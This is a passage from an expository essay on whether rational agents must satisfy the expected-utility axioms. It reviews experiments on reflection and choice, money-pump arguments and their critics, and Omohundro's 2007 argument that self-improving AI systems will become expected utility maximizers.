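Savage is also an unusual test case because he wrote the theory he was being asked to obey. Mongin describes a series of experiments in which other people had a chance to reflect.

The first experiment was Kenneth MacCrimmon's, published in 1968, with 38 subjects from business. They made choices like Allais's and then read two written answers, supposedly by earlier participants. One writer chose Gambles 2 and 4, with an argument resembling the independence axiom, and the other chose Gambles 1 and 4, appealing to the value of certainty. Each subject said which answer he preferred and why. After two more rounds with small variations, MacCrimmon interviewed the subjects in person, and they moved towards the axiom during the interviews.

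The weak point is the interviews, which MacCrimmon used to check that his subjects had understood the answers. A subject could easily have taken his explanations as a hint about which answer was correct. Mongin adds that MacCrimmon doesn't report how many of the subjects who changed their choices ended up with ones that matched the reasons they had accepted.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. Their 29 subjects faced Allais's choices stated as bare probabilities. According to Dietrich and colleagues, 59% began with the Allais pattern, Gambles 1 and 4, and the rest chose the safer gamble both times. Those with the Allais pattern then read Savage's argument, attributed to a fictional Dr S, while the others read a defence of the Allais pattern, attributed to a fictional Dr A. Everyone could then choose again.

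Most people in both groups kept their original choices, and Dr A was slightly more persuasive than Dr S. Mongin reports that 17 of the 29 subjects (59%) chose the Allais pattern after reading the arguments, the same share that the other account gives for before they read them. Either one account assigns the figure to the wrong round, or as many people switched to the Allais pattern as switched away from it.

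A sample of 29 is too small to conclude much from the difference between Dr S and Dr A. But the design has a clear advantage over MacCrimmon's, because the experimenters argued against each subject's choice. If subjects had mainly wanted to please the experimenters, many in both groups should have switched.

Slovic and Tversky also ran the experiment in the opposite order, with 39 new subjects who rated the two arguments before making any choices. These subjects tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but their choices clearly conformed to expected utility. Slovic and Tversky didn't know how to reconcile this with their other experiment, and drew no overall conclusion. The arguments may have drawn subjects' attention to the structure of the gambles, whichever argument they thought was better. If so, a person's opinion of an axiom doesn't reliably predict whether she will follow it.

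In another experiment from 1974, Moskowitz let subjects discuss the arguments with one another between two rounds of choices. Their choices moved towards expected utility, although a significant proportion of subjects kept the Allais pattern. Subjects had no interviewer to defer to in these discussions, but they could still have followed whoever in the group seemed most confident.

In 1979, after 19 subjects had made a long series of choices, MacCrimmon and Larsson asked them to rate general rules for choosing from 0 to 10. On average, the subjects rated a rule that favours certainty higher than rules based on expected utility. Ten of the 19 had made Allais-type choices entirely consistent with the expected utility rules, but even they gave the certainty rule a higher average rating. Average ratings for all the rules were fairly high, so the subjects may have been inclined to approve of any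 rule that sounded sensible. The subjects didn't choose again after rating the rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of them would have revised their choices.

Mongin thinks such experiments could do more than count the people who switch. He proposes classing subjects as rational if their final choices agree with the general rules they have endorsed, and then looking at which rules those subjects endorse. He knew of one attempt, in Vincent Eli's 2017 doctoral thesis. More of the subjects Eli classed as rational endorsed a rule favouring certainty than one based on expected utility. Mongin cautions that this result needs checking against a wider set of rules. If it is confirmed, it would mean that people can follow their own principles carefully and consistently without adopting independence.

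### Paying people to choose their axioms

In the early experiments, subjects read an argument about a particular pair of choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead asked people which general rules they wanted to follow before showing them choices in which they might break those rules.

The experiment had three parts. In the first, the experimenters explained six axioms with coloured circles instead of algebra, and subjects decided whether to adopt each one. Three of the axioms were transitivity, independence and branch independence. Under branch independence, a condition much like the sure-thing principle, replacing a part that two gambles share with another shared part should not change the preference between them. The other three were that a person should prefer a gamble with better chances of the higher prizes, that removing an unchosen option should not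 change the choice, and that a person should choose the same way when offered the same pair again.

Adopting an axiom could affect what a subject was paid. If she had adopted transitivity and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could give her A rather than C without asking. Otherwise, she would make that choice herself. Nielsen and Rehbeck consider this a demanding test because people generally dislike having choices made for them.

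In the second part, subjects chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30, and some of these choices were likely to produce violations. In the third, each subject saw any conflicts between her choices and the axioms she had adopted. She could change her choices, give up the axiom, do some of both, or leave everything as it was.

Subjects adopted the axioms about 85% of the time, but those who had adopted an axiom later violated it about as often as those who had not. When subjects saw that their choices conflicted with an axiom they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. In just over a third of cases, they left the conflict in place but still said they wanted to follow the axiom.

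These figures combine all six axioms, and the correction rate for the sure-thing principle was lower. Of all subjects, 83% wanted to follow it, and 75% of those violated it. After seeing the conflict, 34% of these violators changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle. So out of every 100 people who wanted to follow the principle, about 25 did so unprompted and about 25 more did so after seeing the conflict.

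Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2024), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, also let subjects revise either the axioms they had chosen or their choices between gambles. They separate behaviour that has a clear interpretation from behaviour that does not. A subject who keeps both an axiom and a choice that violates it is hard to interpret. She may think the axiom has exceptions, may not have understood the conflict, or may not think a prize of a few dollars is worth the trouble.

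A later version, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), contrasts experiments that introduce axioms in abstract terms with those that confront people directly. This contrast may partly explain why Nielsen and Rehbeck's results differ from Slovic and Tversky's. Agreeing with independence is easier when it is about coloured circles than when it means risking a guaranteed $500,000, or taking the smaller of two prizes at almost the same odds.

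### Pressure and slips

People might adopt axioms because they think the experimenter wants them to. To check this, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered each axiom in a reversed form. The reversed version of transitivity was that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should get C over A. Subjects adopted these reversed rules only about 10% of the time, and were much more likely to give them up later than to give up the real axioms. According to the online appendix, 60% of subjects adopted all six axioms, and 64.5% adopted none of the reversed ones.

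A general willingness to agree, or a wish to avoid the effort of choosing, therefore can't explain most of the support for the axioms, since either would have led people to adopt the reversed rules as well. Pressure could still have affected the revisions, because showing people a conflict between their rules and their choices hints fairly strongly that something needs fixing. But the experimenters didn't suggest whether to change the rules or the choices, and subjects were free to leave the conflict alone, as they often did.

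Ordinary carelessness is harder to rule out. Suppose a woman really prefers Gambles 1 and 3 but carelessly picks the wrong gamble one time in five. The chance that she gets exactly one of the two choices wrong, and so appears to violate the axiom, is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%. If she chooses again just as carelessly, she has a 68% chance of appearing to satisfy it. An experimenter who looked only at people like her who had begun with a violation would see about two thirds of them "correct" it, though none had reflected. Of those who had begun without a violation, 32% would acquire one.

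For this reason it helps to count switches in both directions, as Slovic and Tversky's design allows. Such slips would also lead people to choose Gambles 2 and 3 as often as Gambles 1 and 4 (for this woman, 16% each). According to Dietrich and colleagues, every violation in Slovic and Tversky's first round followed the Allais pattern, so random slips do not explain those violations well.

Nielsen and Rehbeck do not establish what caused the mistakes in their experiment. They count a violation as a mistake if the person would not maintain it once she fully understood the axiom and her choices, including violations due to random error. This definition is reasonable for studying what people want, but a forecaster needs to know more, because someone who corrects a mistake when it is pointed out may make it just as often in the future.

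### Which axioms people adopt, and how reliably

People readily accept transitivity and independence as general rules, and Nielsen and Rehbeck's test with reversed axioms makes it unlikely that they are just agreeing with whatever rule they are shown. Their acceptance of independence is less stable when they face choices like Allais's. Some people revise their choices to fit the axiom, as Savage did. Others understand his argument and keep their choices anyway, and some who had satisfied the axiom change their minds after hearing the argument against it.

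There is less evidence about the other two axioms, continuity and completeness. Neither was among the six that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested. Their subjects had to choose one gamble from each set, so the experiment could not detect indifference, let alone the absence of any preference. Savage excluded incomparable options from his theory for simplicity, though he recognised that people sometimes feel undecided. Dietrich and colleagues leave open how, if at all, he would have corrected a violation of completeness. Broome's objection suggests that reflection would help least with such violations.

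A correction rate of about half is also limited evidence of what people will do unprompted. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, someone else found and pointed out the violations. Subjects who revised those choices might still violate the axiom in new ones. Mongin recommends using different choices in the final round than in the first, partly to distinguish people who are applying a rule from people who are merely repeating themselves.

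Even among people, those who correct their violations are not clearly more capable than those who don't. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter online experiment on independence alone, in which subjects also took the cognitive reflection test, a few short problems with tempting wrong answers. Subjects with lower scores were more likely to bring their choices into line with the axiom. Those who did so also decided very quickly. Nielsen and Rehbeck call this analysis only suggestive. Low scorers may have made more slips initially, or been more willing to accept a rule they were shown. Still, if better reasoning removed violations, one would expect the opposite result.

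The human evidence therefore suggests that when people are shown that a choice violates an axiom they already accept, there is a fair chance they will change the choice, and they are more likely to do so than to give up the axiom. It gives little reason to expect that reflection alone will eliminate violations of independence.

A person who has heard Savage's argument and still wants Gambles 1 and 4 may reasonably ask whether her preferences will cost her money. Allais asked for two separate, hypothetical choices, and nobody could use those to take money from her. It is less obvious that she is safe from losing money if the lottery runs in stages and she can change her mind between them.

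## Money pumps and the cost of violating the axioms, from 1955

In 1955 a philosophy journal published an argument in which a man whose preferences violate an axiom pays for it in cash.

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) describes a Mr. S., whose cynical department head offers him a choice of three jobs. He can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because in each case the higher rank outweighs the extra $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the extra $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

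Their first objection is that Mr. S. can't make a rational choice, since whichever job he picks, he prefers another. The department head then charges him $25 to move from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to move from associate to full. After the second payment, the department head remembers that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, the job he started with, than a full professor. The idea came from Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

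The objection about choice only has force for someone who agrees that a rational choice leaves no preferable option behind, but anyone who would rather keep $25 has a reason to avoid the charges. Later writers have mostly used the story to make this second point, about losing money. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, isn't sure that the three writers meant it that way, and the name "money pump" dates only from 1965.

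The argument supports the forecast about AI only if the systems dislike losing something and notice when they are losing it. Gustafsson points out that someone who doesn't care about having more money does nothing irrational by giving it away, so the pump has to take something the agent does care about, which may not be money.

### One dollar a swap

A car buyer prefers the hatchback to the saloon, the saloon to the van, and the van to the hatchback. She owns the hatchback, and a dealer charges $1 for each swap.

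1. She pays $1 to swap the hatchback for the van.
2. She pays $1 to swap the van for the saloon.
3. She pays $1 to swap the saloon for the hatchback.

She now has the car she started with and $3 less, and the dealer can begin again.

She could avoid this by never paying for anything, however much she preferred it. Gustafsson rules that out by assuming that anyone who prefers one thing to another would pay some sum, perhaps a tiny one, to get it.

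The pump also needs a strict preference at every step, so it doesn't cover every violation of transitivity, as Mongin (2012) notes in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*. A second buyer might prefer the hatchback to the saloon but be indifferent between the saloon and the van, and between the van and the hatchback. She violates transitivity too, but she has no reason to pay to swap cars when she doesn't mind which she gets.

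Mongin thinks the most interesting repair is Gustafsson's 2010 proposal, which replaces the cars with lottery tickets. Suppose a die roll determines which car each ticket wins.

| | Die shows 1 or 2 | Die shows 3 or 4 | Die shows 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | hatchback | saloon | van |
| Ticket Y | saloon | van | hatchback |
| Ticket Z | van | hatchback | saloon |

On a 1 or 2, ticket X wins the hatchback and ticket Y wins the saloon, so X is better. On any other number, the second buyer is indifferent between the cars the two tickets win. X is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so she should prefer it. By the same reasoning she should prefer Y to Z and Z to X, so the dealer can pump her with the tickets instead of the cars. The repair assumes that she prefers a ticket that is never worse and sometimes better, an assumption few people would deny.

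### A pump for the Allais gambles

The lottery from Savage's table can be run in two stages. Gamble 3 pays $500,000 on tickets 1 to 11, and Gamble 4 pays $2,500,000 on tickets 2 to 11. Suppose a woman holds Gamble 3 but prefers Gamble 4, and would also rather have $500,000 for certain than a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000.

1. She pays $1 to swap Gamble 3 for Gamble 4.
2. The organiser draws a ticket and announces only whether it is one of tickets 1 to 11. If it isn't, she wins nothing.
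3. If it is, she has ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. She pays another $1 to swap this for $500,000, which is what Gamble 3 would now pay her.

Whichever ticket comes up, she is worse off than if she had kept Gamble 3, by $2 on tickets 1 to 11 and by $1 on all the others.

The swap back depends on her preferring the certain $500,000 in the third step. Gustafsson notes that someone can have Allais's preferences without this one. But a woman with the opposite preference can still be pumped, using the other pair of gambles. She holds Gamble 2 and pays $1 to swap it for Gamble 1, which is $500,000 for certain. If the organiser then announces that the drawn ticket is one of 1 to 11, she pays another $1 to swap the $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Whichever ticket is drawn, she again ends up with what her original gamble would have given her, minus $1 or $2.

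### An agent that looks ahead

These pumps work only on someone who treats every offer as the last. Suppose the car buyer knows from the start that the dealer will make three offers. She can work backwards from the final one. If she had the saloon by then, she would pay to swap it for the hatchback. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with the hatchback, so she would refuse it because she prefers the van. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with the van, so she accepts it and then stops trading. She has paid $1 for a car she prefers to the one she had.

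The woman with Gamble 3 can do the same. She declines to swap it for Gamble 4 because she sees that she would later pay to swap back, which would leave her with Gamble 3 less $1 or $2.

Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the simple pumps. He adds that a dealer who conceals his later offers exploits the buyer's ignorance, and that losing to someone who knows more does not show that the buyer's preferences are irrational. *Levi on money pumps and diachronic dutch books* also stipulates that the exploiter must know no more than the agent. A convincing pump therefore has to work on someone who knows every offer in advance.

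One version of the money pump, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, uses a dealer who returns with another offer if the buyer refuses the first. Gustafsson objects that this version works only if the buyer trusts herself to choose rationally even after she has made an irrational choice, and he doubts that rationality requires such trust.

He prefers a pump that he published with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz in 2020, in which the agent pays at the start. The buyer again has the hatchback. The dealer makes these offers in order and leaves as soon as the buyer accepts one.

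1. Pay $1 and keep the hatchback.
2. Swap the hatchback for the saloon, free of charge.
3. Swap the hatchback for the van, free of charge.

She would take the van at the third offer, because she prefers it to the hatchback. She would take the saloon at the second, because refusing it would leave her with the van. So the first offer is a choice between the hatchback less $1 and the saloon, and she pays the dollar. She knows she could keep the hatchback for nothing by refusing all three offers, but she also knows she wouldn't refuse them all. A longer version costs her more than $1 million, provided that adding a little money to every option doesn't change her preferences.

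Gustafsson's pump for the Allais pattern adapts an argument by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa and starts with a coin toss. The woman holds a ticket that gives her Gamble 3 on heads and Gamble 2 on tails. After the toss, the organiser will offer, for $2, to replace Gamble 3 with Gamble 4 or Gamble 2 with Gamble 1. If she has Allais's preferences, she will accept whichever offer she gets.

Before the toss, however, swapping doesn't change her chances. A coin toss between gambles 3 and 2 gives her a 5% chance of $2,500,000, a 50% chance of $500,000 and a 45% chance of nothing, and so does a coin toss between gambles 4 and 1. She can see that she is about to spend $2 for no improvement. When the organiser offers to go away for $1, she accepts, though she could have kept her ticket for free by refusing every offer. This pump works regardless of how she values a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000.

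### What the later pumps assume

Gustafsson's agents are neither short-sighted nor badly informed, but his arguments still need a good deal to be true of them.

- Their preferences stay the same throughout.
- They predict their own later choices and take these into account, at least as long as they have made no irrational choice so far.
- At each point they consider only the options still open to them. It makes no difference what they could have had earlier or what risks they have run.
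- They dislike paying a fee for the same chances of the same prizes.
- If a set of preferences would lead to a sure loss in some possible situation, that is enough to make it irrational, even if the situation never arises.

The arguments also build on one another. The argument for full independence assumes completeness and transitivity, so anyone who rejects completeness can resist it. The argument for a weaker version of independence, which only forbids the agent to reverse a preference when both options become part of a larger gamble, assumes neither.

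The last assumption in the list suits a philosopher asking what rationality requires, but it is less useful to a forecaster, who needs to know what losses AI systems will actually suffer.

She should also be careful about assuming that preferences stay the same. Gustafsson cites a 2016 finding that people don't let anyone pump them over and over. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks people who change their preferences to escape a pump have learned the lesson of the argument. But after losing $3, the car buyer could also escape by no longer dealing with this dealer, and her preferences could be as cyclic as before. Davidson and colleagues had already seen how hard it would be to tell cyclic preferences from changed ones. Mr. S. makes his three choices at different times, so an observer can't be sure that he didn't change his mind between them.

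### Machina and the risks already run

The pumps for independence depend on what the woman does once the organiser has ruled out tickets 12 to 100. Gustafsson has her choose as if those tickets had never been in the draw. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) denied that someone who violates independence would choose this way. For such a person, the value of one possible result depends on what else might have happened. A risk she has already run can still affect what she wants next, just as a meal she has already eaten can.

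Suppose Machina's agent has swapped Gamble 3 for Gamble 4, and the organiser then rules out the 89 tickets on which both gambles pay nothing. She treats her remaining options as parts of the original gambles. Gamble 4 is a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000 plus the risk she has already run, and Gamble 3 is a certain $500,000 plus the same risk. She preferred Gamble 4 at the start and still does, so she refuses to swap back and loses nothing.

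If she had begun with Gambles 1 and 2 instead, a draw of any of the 89 tickets would have paid her $500,000. Once those tickets were ruled out, she would face the same two options and take the certain $500,000, because that completes Gamble 1. So she chooses differently between the same options depending on how she reached them, which Gustafsson's third assumption forbids.

In Machina's best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than just hand it to one of them. Abigail wins the toss, and the mother now prefers to give her the treat, although she had no preference between the children beforehand. It seems perfectly reasonable for her to take into account a toss that is over.

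Gustafsson answers that the mother cares about fairness. A treat that Abigail gets fairly is a different outcome from one she gets unfairly, and if outcomes are described this way, the mother no longer has to look back at the toss. He accepts such distinctions only where it is rational to care about them, and he thinks it is not rational to care about past risks or lost opportunities.

Many people would disagree about the Allais case. Winning nothing is surely more disappointing for someone who had 89 tickets worth $500,000 each than for someone whose 89 tickets were blank. If we count that disappointment as part of the outcome, her choices may satisfy expected utility theory, as the polite guest's choices of cake turned out to be consistent. But this explanation depends on people feeling disappointed, and an AI system without anything similar would need another reason to treat the two cases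 differently.

### McClennen and the agent that keeps to its plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended what he called resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts a plan and carries it out, even where she would have chosen differently without it. A resolute car buyer decides to refuse all three of the dealer's offers, does so, and keeps the hatchback without paying. A resolute woman with Gamble 4 decides not to swap back, and she declines the $500,000 when the organiser offers it.

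Gustafsson asks how she manages it. He goes through the possible answers and rejects each as a reply to the pump.

She might refuse the van when the dealer offers it, even though she still prefers it to the hatchback. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, because her preferences are supposed to include everything she cares about. One could reply that she does better by following the plan than if she had never adopted it. He answers that this was a good reason to adopt the plan, but once she would rather have the van, refusing it no longer gets her what she wants.

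She might instead change her preferences to match the plan, so that the van no longer tempts her. Gustafsson counts this as a success for the argument, because she has given up the preferences it was meant to criticize.

Or she might make herself unable to accept the later offers, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. But the dealer's three offers give her no way to do this. Adding a way to bind herself changes the problem by giving her another option, and one can set the price of that option so high that she won't take it.

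Finally, she might care about keeping to her plans, or about not being a victim, for its own sake. Gustafsson compares this to worrying about sunk costs. Once she has swapped the hatchback for the van and the van for the saloon, she can no longer keep the hatchback for free, and he sees no reason why that lost chance should affect whether she now pays $1 to get it back.

Most of this concerns whether a resolute agent is rational. Apart from the point about the price of the rope, it doesn't show that she loses money. Gustafsson's exchange with the philosopher Arif Ahmed shows the difference. Ahmed proposed in 2017 that agents with cyclic preferences should regulate themselves, roughly by avoiding any option that could lead to a result they would have rejected when choosing between all the results at once. Gustafsson replies that his argument about looking ahead still shows that these agents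 are irrational. Ahmed responds that they still avoid exploitation, which Gustafsson calls irrelevant to whether rationality forbids cyclic preferences.

Whether an agent with cyclic preferences actually loses money may well be irrelevant to whether those preferences are irrational, but it is the main issue for the forecast about AI. The money pump argument appealed to people because it replaced "you would be irrational" with "you would lose", and this defence of the axioms goes back to "you would be irrational". If a system can keep both its cyclic preferences and its money, it has no financial reason to change those preferences.

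*Money Pump with Foresight* takes a middle position. It argues that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but that rationality doesn't require resoluteness because it applies to each action separately and not to a whole course of action. On this view, some rational agents with cyclic preferences would pay the dealer and others would not, so a forecaster would have to know whether a given agent was resolute.

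### Buchak's risk-weighted agent

In 2013 the philosopher Lara Buchak defended Allais's preferences with her own theory, which adds an attitude to risk to an agent's utilities and probabilities. A function r expresses this attitude by determining how much a chance of doing better counts.

To evaluate a gamble, start with the utility of its worst outcome, which the agent is sure to get at least. Then add each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of getting that improvement or more. With three outcomes whose utilities rise from u₁ to u₃, the value is:

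u₁ + r(probability of at least u₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(probability of u₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that is only probable counts for less than it does in expected utility theory. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, winning $500,000 a utility of 1, and winning $2,500,000 a utility of 2.

| | Risk-weighted value, r(p) = p² | Expected utility |
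|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 | 1.09 |
| Gamble 3 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.11 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 | 0.20 |

The risk-weighted agent chooses Gambles 1 and 4, as Allais expected. An expected utility maximizer with the same utilities would choose Gambles 2 and 4.

The formula belongs to a family, described in Mongin's 1997 survey, in which a function distorts the probabilities. Calculated Mongin's way, the 1% chance of nothing in Gamble 2 gets a weight of 1.99%, and the 10% chance of $2,500,000 gets a weight of 1%. Buchak's agent still knows that the chance of nothing is 1%, so the distortion is not a mistake about the odds. She gives more weight than an expected utility maximizer would to how badly things might go, and Buchak holds that how much weight to give this is up to her, as her utilities are, without making her irrational.

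Mongin reports that decision theorists favour this family because it respects a principle that earlier formulas with distorted probabilities could violate. Under this principle, an agent prefers one gamble to another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of prize and a better chance of reaching some level. Buchak's agent therefore never picks a gamble that is worse in this sense in a single choice, so if she loses money because of her attitude to risk, it will be over a series of choices.

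And over a series she can. Suppose she holds Gamble 1, a certain $500,000. The organiser says that if one of tickets 1 to 11 comes up, he will let her swap the money for ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. At that point the swap would be worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, to her and the $500,000 only 1, so she knows she will accept. But accepting turns what she now holds into Gamble 2, which is worth 0.9901, so she would pay the organiser not to make the offer. If her utility rises evenly between nothing and $500,000, she would pay up to $4,950, though she could have kept the full $500,000 by turning the offer down.

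Buchak replies to arguments of this kind that the agent can't make sure at the start that she will turn the offer down, because she can't control what she will choose later. So she can't simply choose to keep the full $500,000, and paying is the best she can do. Gustafsson agrees that paying is rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they are the reason she can't trust herself to refuse.

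Here the agent loses money, unlike Machina's and McClennen's. She could stop losing it by adopting either of their approaches while keeping r as it is. She could also decide that an occasional payment is a fair price for her caution, just as people pay a bank to lock up their savings so that they can't spend them.

### Continuity has no pump

Gustafsson illustrates a violation of continuity with candy bars. Someone prefers two bars to one, and one bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, to get the second bar. Continuity requires her to accept the risk once it is small enough.

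To try to pump her, we could give her a gamble that yields two candy bars with a one-in-a-million chance of death, and then offer to remove the risk for a penny. She pays, because she prefers two bars less a penny to one bar, and one bar to the gamble. Bales points out that such an agent will pay the same penny to remove a risk of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and so on, however small the risk.

But it never becomes nothing, because in one case in a million the penny saves her life. She buys a real reduction in risk at a price she is happy with, while the car buyer pays and gets nothing in return, whatever happens.

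The axiom also rules out the opposite attitude, a willingness to give up a fixed sum for any chance, however small, of an enormous prize. Gustafsson says an exploiter can come as close as he likes to taking such a person's money for nothing, and he proposes that it is also irrational to be exploitable in this way. He concedes that this principle may be less plausible than the one behind ordinary money pumps. Her payments make sense if she values the prize infinitely more than the money, but then she should be willing to pay any finite sum for any increase in her chances, which he finds fanatical. He concludes that the argument is compelling only for agents who have no such infinite differences in their preferences, or who are not rationally allowed to have them.

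He also mentions a rule that violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms, and an agent who follows it can't be pumped into a sure loss. She prefers whichever of two gambles has the lower chance of the worst outcome. If those chances are equal, she compares the chances of the next-worst outcome, and so on upwards. No ordinary utility function describes her choices.

This matters for the argument that Bales reconstructs, because one of its premises is that violating any of the axioms makes an agent exploitable. Bales considers replacing that premise with the claim that capable AI systems will also avoid these near-pumps, but he is sceptical. Suppose developers built a system that never accepts a higher chance of killing someone for the sake of its other goals. It would willingly pay its penny every time. Its difficulties would be practical. Almost any two actions differ slightly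 in the risk they pose to somebody, so its other goals would hardly ever affect what it did.

### Whether becoming more rational leads to expected utility

A defender of the axioms can admit that Machina's and McClennen's agents keep their money, and ask what they must do to keep it. Machina's agent has to remember the risks it has run, because it may need to choose differently when it faces the same choice again. McClennen's agent has to carry out plans that it might now prefer to drop. If Buchak's agent does neither, it will sometimes pay to avoid a free offer.

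An expected utility maximizer whose preferences don't change has none of these problems. At each later choice, it still wants to do what it originally planned. It can ignore everything that might have happened but didn't, and it never has to protect itself from its own future decisions. This is probably the best argument for independence, and it holds even if nobody is trying to exploit the agent with a money pump.

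Critics sometimes object that money pumps prove too much, because an endless series of offers can apparently exploit anyone. For example, a dealer could keep offering an agent more money and let her leave with it at any point, but take it all back and charge a fee if she never stops. Each offer looks worth accepting, yet she loses money if she accepts them all. Gustafsson replies that an agent who looks ahead would not do this. If rationality required her to accept every later offer, accepting the first would lose her money, so she should refuse it. Rationality therefore can't require her to accept them all, and he extends the reply to show that it can't permit her to either. An expected utility maximizer with foresight thus avoids the loss, while the car buyer pays at the first of three offers.

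If Gustafsson is right on every point, an agent that became more rational would come closer to maximizing expected utility, at least if nothing was infinitely important to it. Forecasting that capable AI systems will do the same would still require a reason to think they become rational in his sense, which includes ignoring past risks and missed opportunities.

If Machina, McClennen or Buchak is right, rationality allows more than one way of choosing between gambles. An agent could then get much better at logic, at judging probabilities and at working out the consequences of its actions without coming any closer to maximizing expected utility.

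Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply this point to AI in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They observe that alignment researchers have often admitted that people don't maximize expected utility but assumed that sufficiently advanced AI systems will. They draw on arguments that rational agents need not comply with the theory, and conclude that it is a poor guide to designing and analysing AI systems. Developers could instead build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally consistent but can't all be represented by a single utility function. The paper also calls the theory insufficient because it has no standard for which preferences are acceptable, so a system could satisfy every axiom and still prefer terrible outcomes.

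Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover many topics, and they say their arguments are brief and not meant to be decisive. The claim about what rationality requires is only as strong as the replies to the money pumps, which philosophers still dispute. The claim about design is better supported, because developers can build a system that violates independence whether or not rationality permits it. Buchak's formula with r(p) = p², for example, would fit in a few lines of code. But this doesn't establish that such a system would keep choosing that way if it could rewrite those lines.

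## Omohundro's argument from self-improvement, from 2007

In September 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro said at a conference in San Francisco that systems able to rewrite their own code would change the lines that made them violate the axioms of expected utility theory. He said they would all end up choosing as the theory prescribes. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build such a system.

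Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, defines a self-improving AI as a system that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to do better. Someone who understands today's version of such a system may not understand what it turns itself into, but Omohundro argues that its general form is predictable, whether it begins as a neural network, a theorem prover or an evolved program. His argument has four steps.

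1. Almost anything a system might aim at takes space, time, matter and usable energy. With more of these resources, it can achieve its aim better.
2. Some preferences make a system use up resources and get nothing for them, by its own standards. Omohundro calls these vulnerabilities.
3. A system that can examine and change itself will look for its vulnerabilities and remove them.
4. A system with no vulnerabilities acts as an expected utility maximizer.

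Omohundro's example of a vulnerability is an agent that prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It drives from Palo Alto to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, then back to Palo Alto. If each leg takes a gallon of petrol, the agent ends up where it started with three gallons less and the same reason to set off again. The car buyer with cyclic preferences lost her money to a dealer, but this agent wastes its petrol without anyone exploiting it.

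On each leg of the trip, the agent moves to a city it prefers to the one it left. The loss is visible only when we compare the start of the trip with the end, when the agent is back in the same city with less fuel.

Omohundro thinks two other kinds of vulnerability matter more. One involves gambles with known odds, such as roulette, and the other involves choices where the agent has to estimate the odds, such as betting on a horse or picking the faster of two motorways. In both, a bookmaker may be able to offer bets that the agent accepts and that lose it money whatever happens.

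The fourth step is too strong if the critics of money pumps are right. An agent that always minimizes the chance of the worst outcome violates continuity, but no series of trades can force it into a sure loss. An agent with cyclic preferences could also avoid the loss by resolving to stay in Palo Alto. A system might therefore remove every vulnerability and still not be a maximizer. Most of the argument about AI depends on the third step, the linking premise.

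### Costs in place of axioms

Omohundro saw that he couldn't get a forecast directly from the norm. He said the theory's founders began with a list of axioms that they thought a rational agent had to accept, but it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated origin is "necessarily going to obey a particular set of axioms". He thought it a much stronger argument that breaking the axioms would leave the system worse off, so he restated the theory in terms of vulnerabilities. The driver has a reason to avoid cyclic preferences if it minds losing petrol, whether or not it thinks such preferences are irrational.

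Omohundro also accepted that the theory describes people badly. He called it ironic that economists named their rational agent *Homo economicus*, and he expected this agent to be a much better model of AI systems than of humans. He based this on a difference between evolution and self-improvement, which he illustrated with the example of a bird.

Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in the bumper of his family's car for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. He says that if the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring than males that attacked them. Evolution removes irrational behaviour only in situations that actually occur, whereas a self-improving system can consider situations it has never met and repair itself beforehand.

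Omohundro can answer the objection that people are intelligent and still violate the axioms by pointing to our limited ability to modify ourselves. Omohundro (2008) observes that we don't yet understand our mental "machine code" and can change our hardware only a little. People have still found many ways to improve themselves, including cognitive behavioural therapy, hypnosis, drugs and exercise. He concludes that attempts to stop intelligent systems from improving themselves will probably fail in the long run.

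But people mostly use these methods to become calmer, fitter or better at something, and hardly ever to make their preferences transitive. Human behavior is therefore better evidence that agents try to improve themselves than that their improvements remove violations of the axioms.

### How rational the system has to be already

Early in the 2007 talk, Omohundro says that any system that acts rationally will want to improve itself, and so his argument applies to all AI systems. He then argues that systems become rational by improving themselves. Taken strictly, the two claims together would require a system to be rational before it could start becoming rational.

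The circularity is less of a problem if rationality comes in degrees. A system with thousands of sensible preferences and one cycle among them could notice that it keeps running out of petrol and plan a repair. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short talk from March 2008, starts with a system that has some goal and takes the actions most likely to achieve it. The argument therefore gives us reason to expect that systems that already pursue goals fairly well will come to do so more consistently, but not that a system without much of a goal will acquire one.

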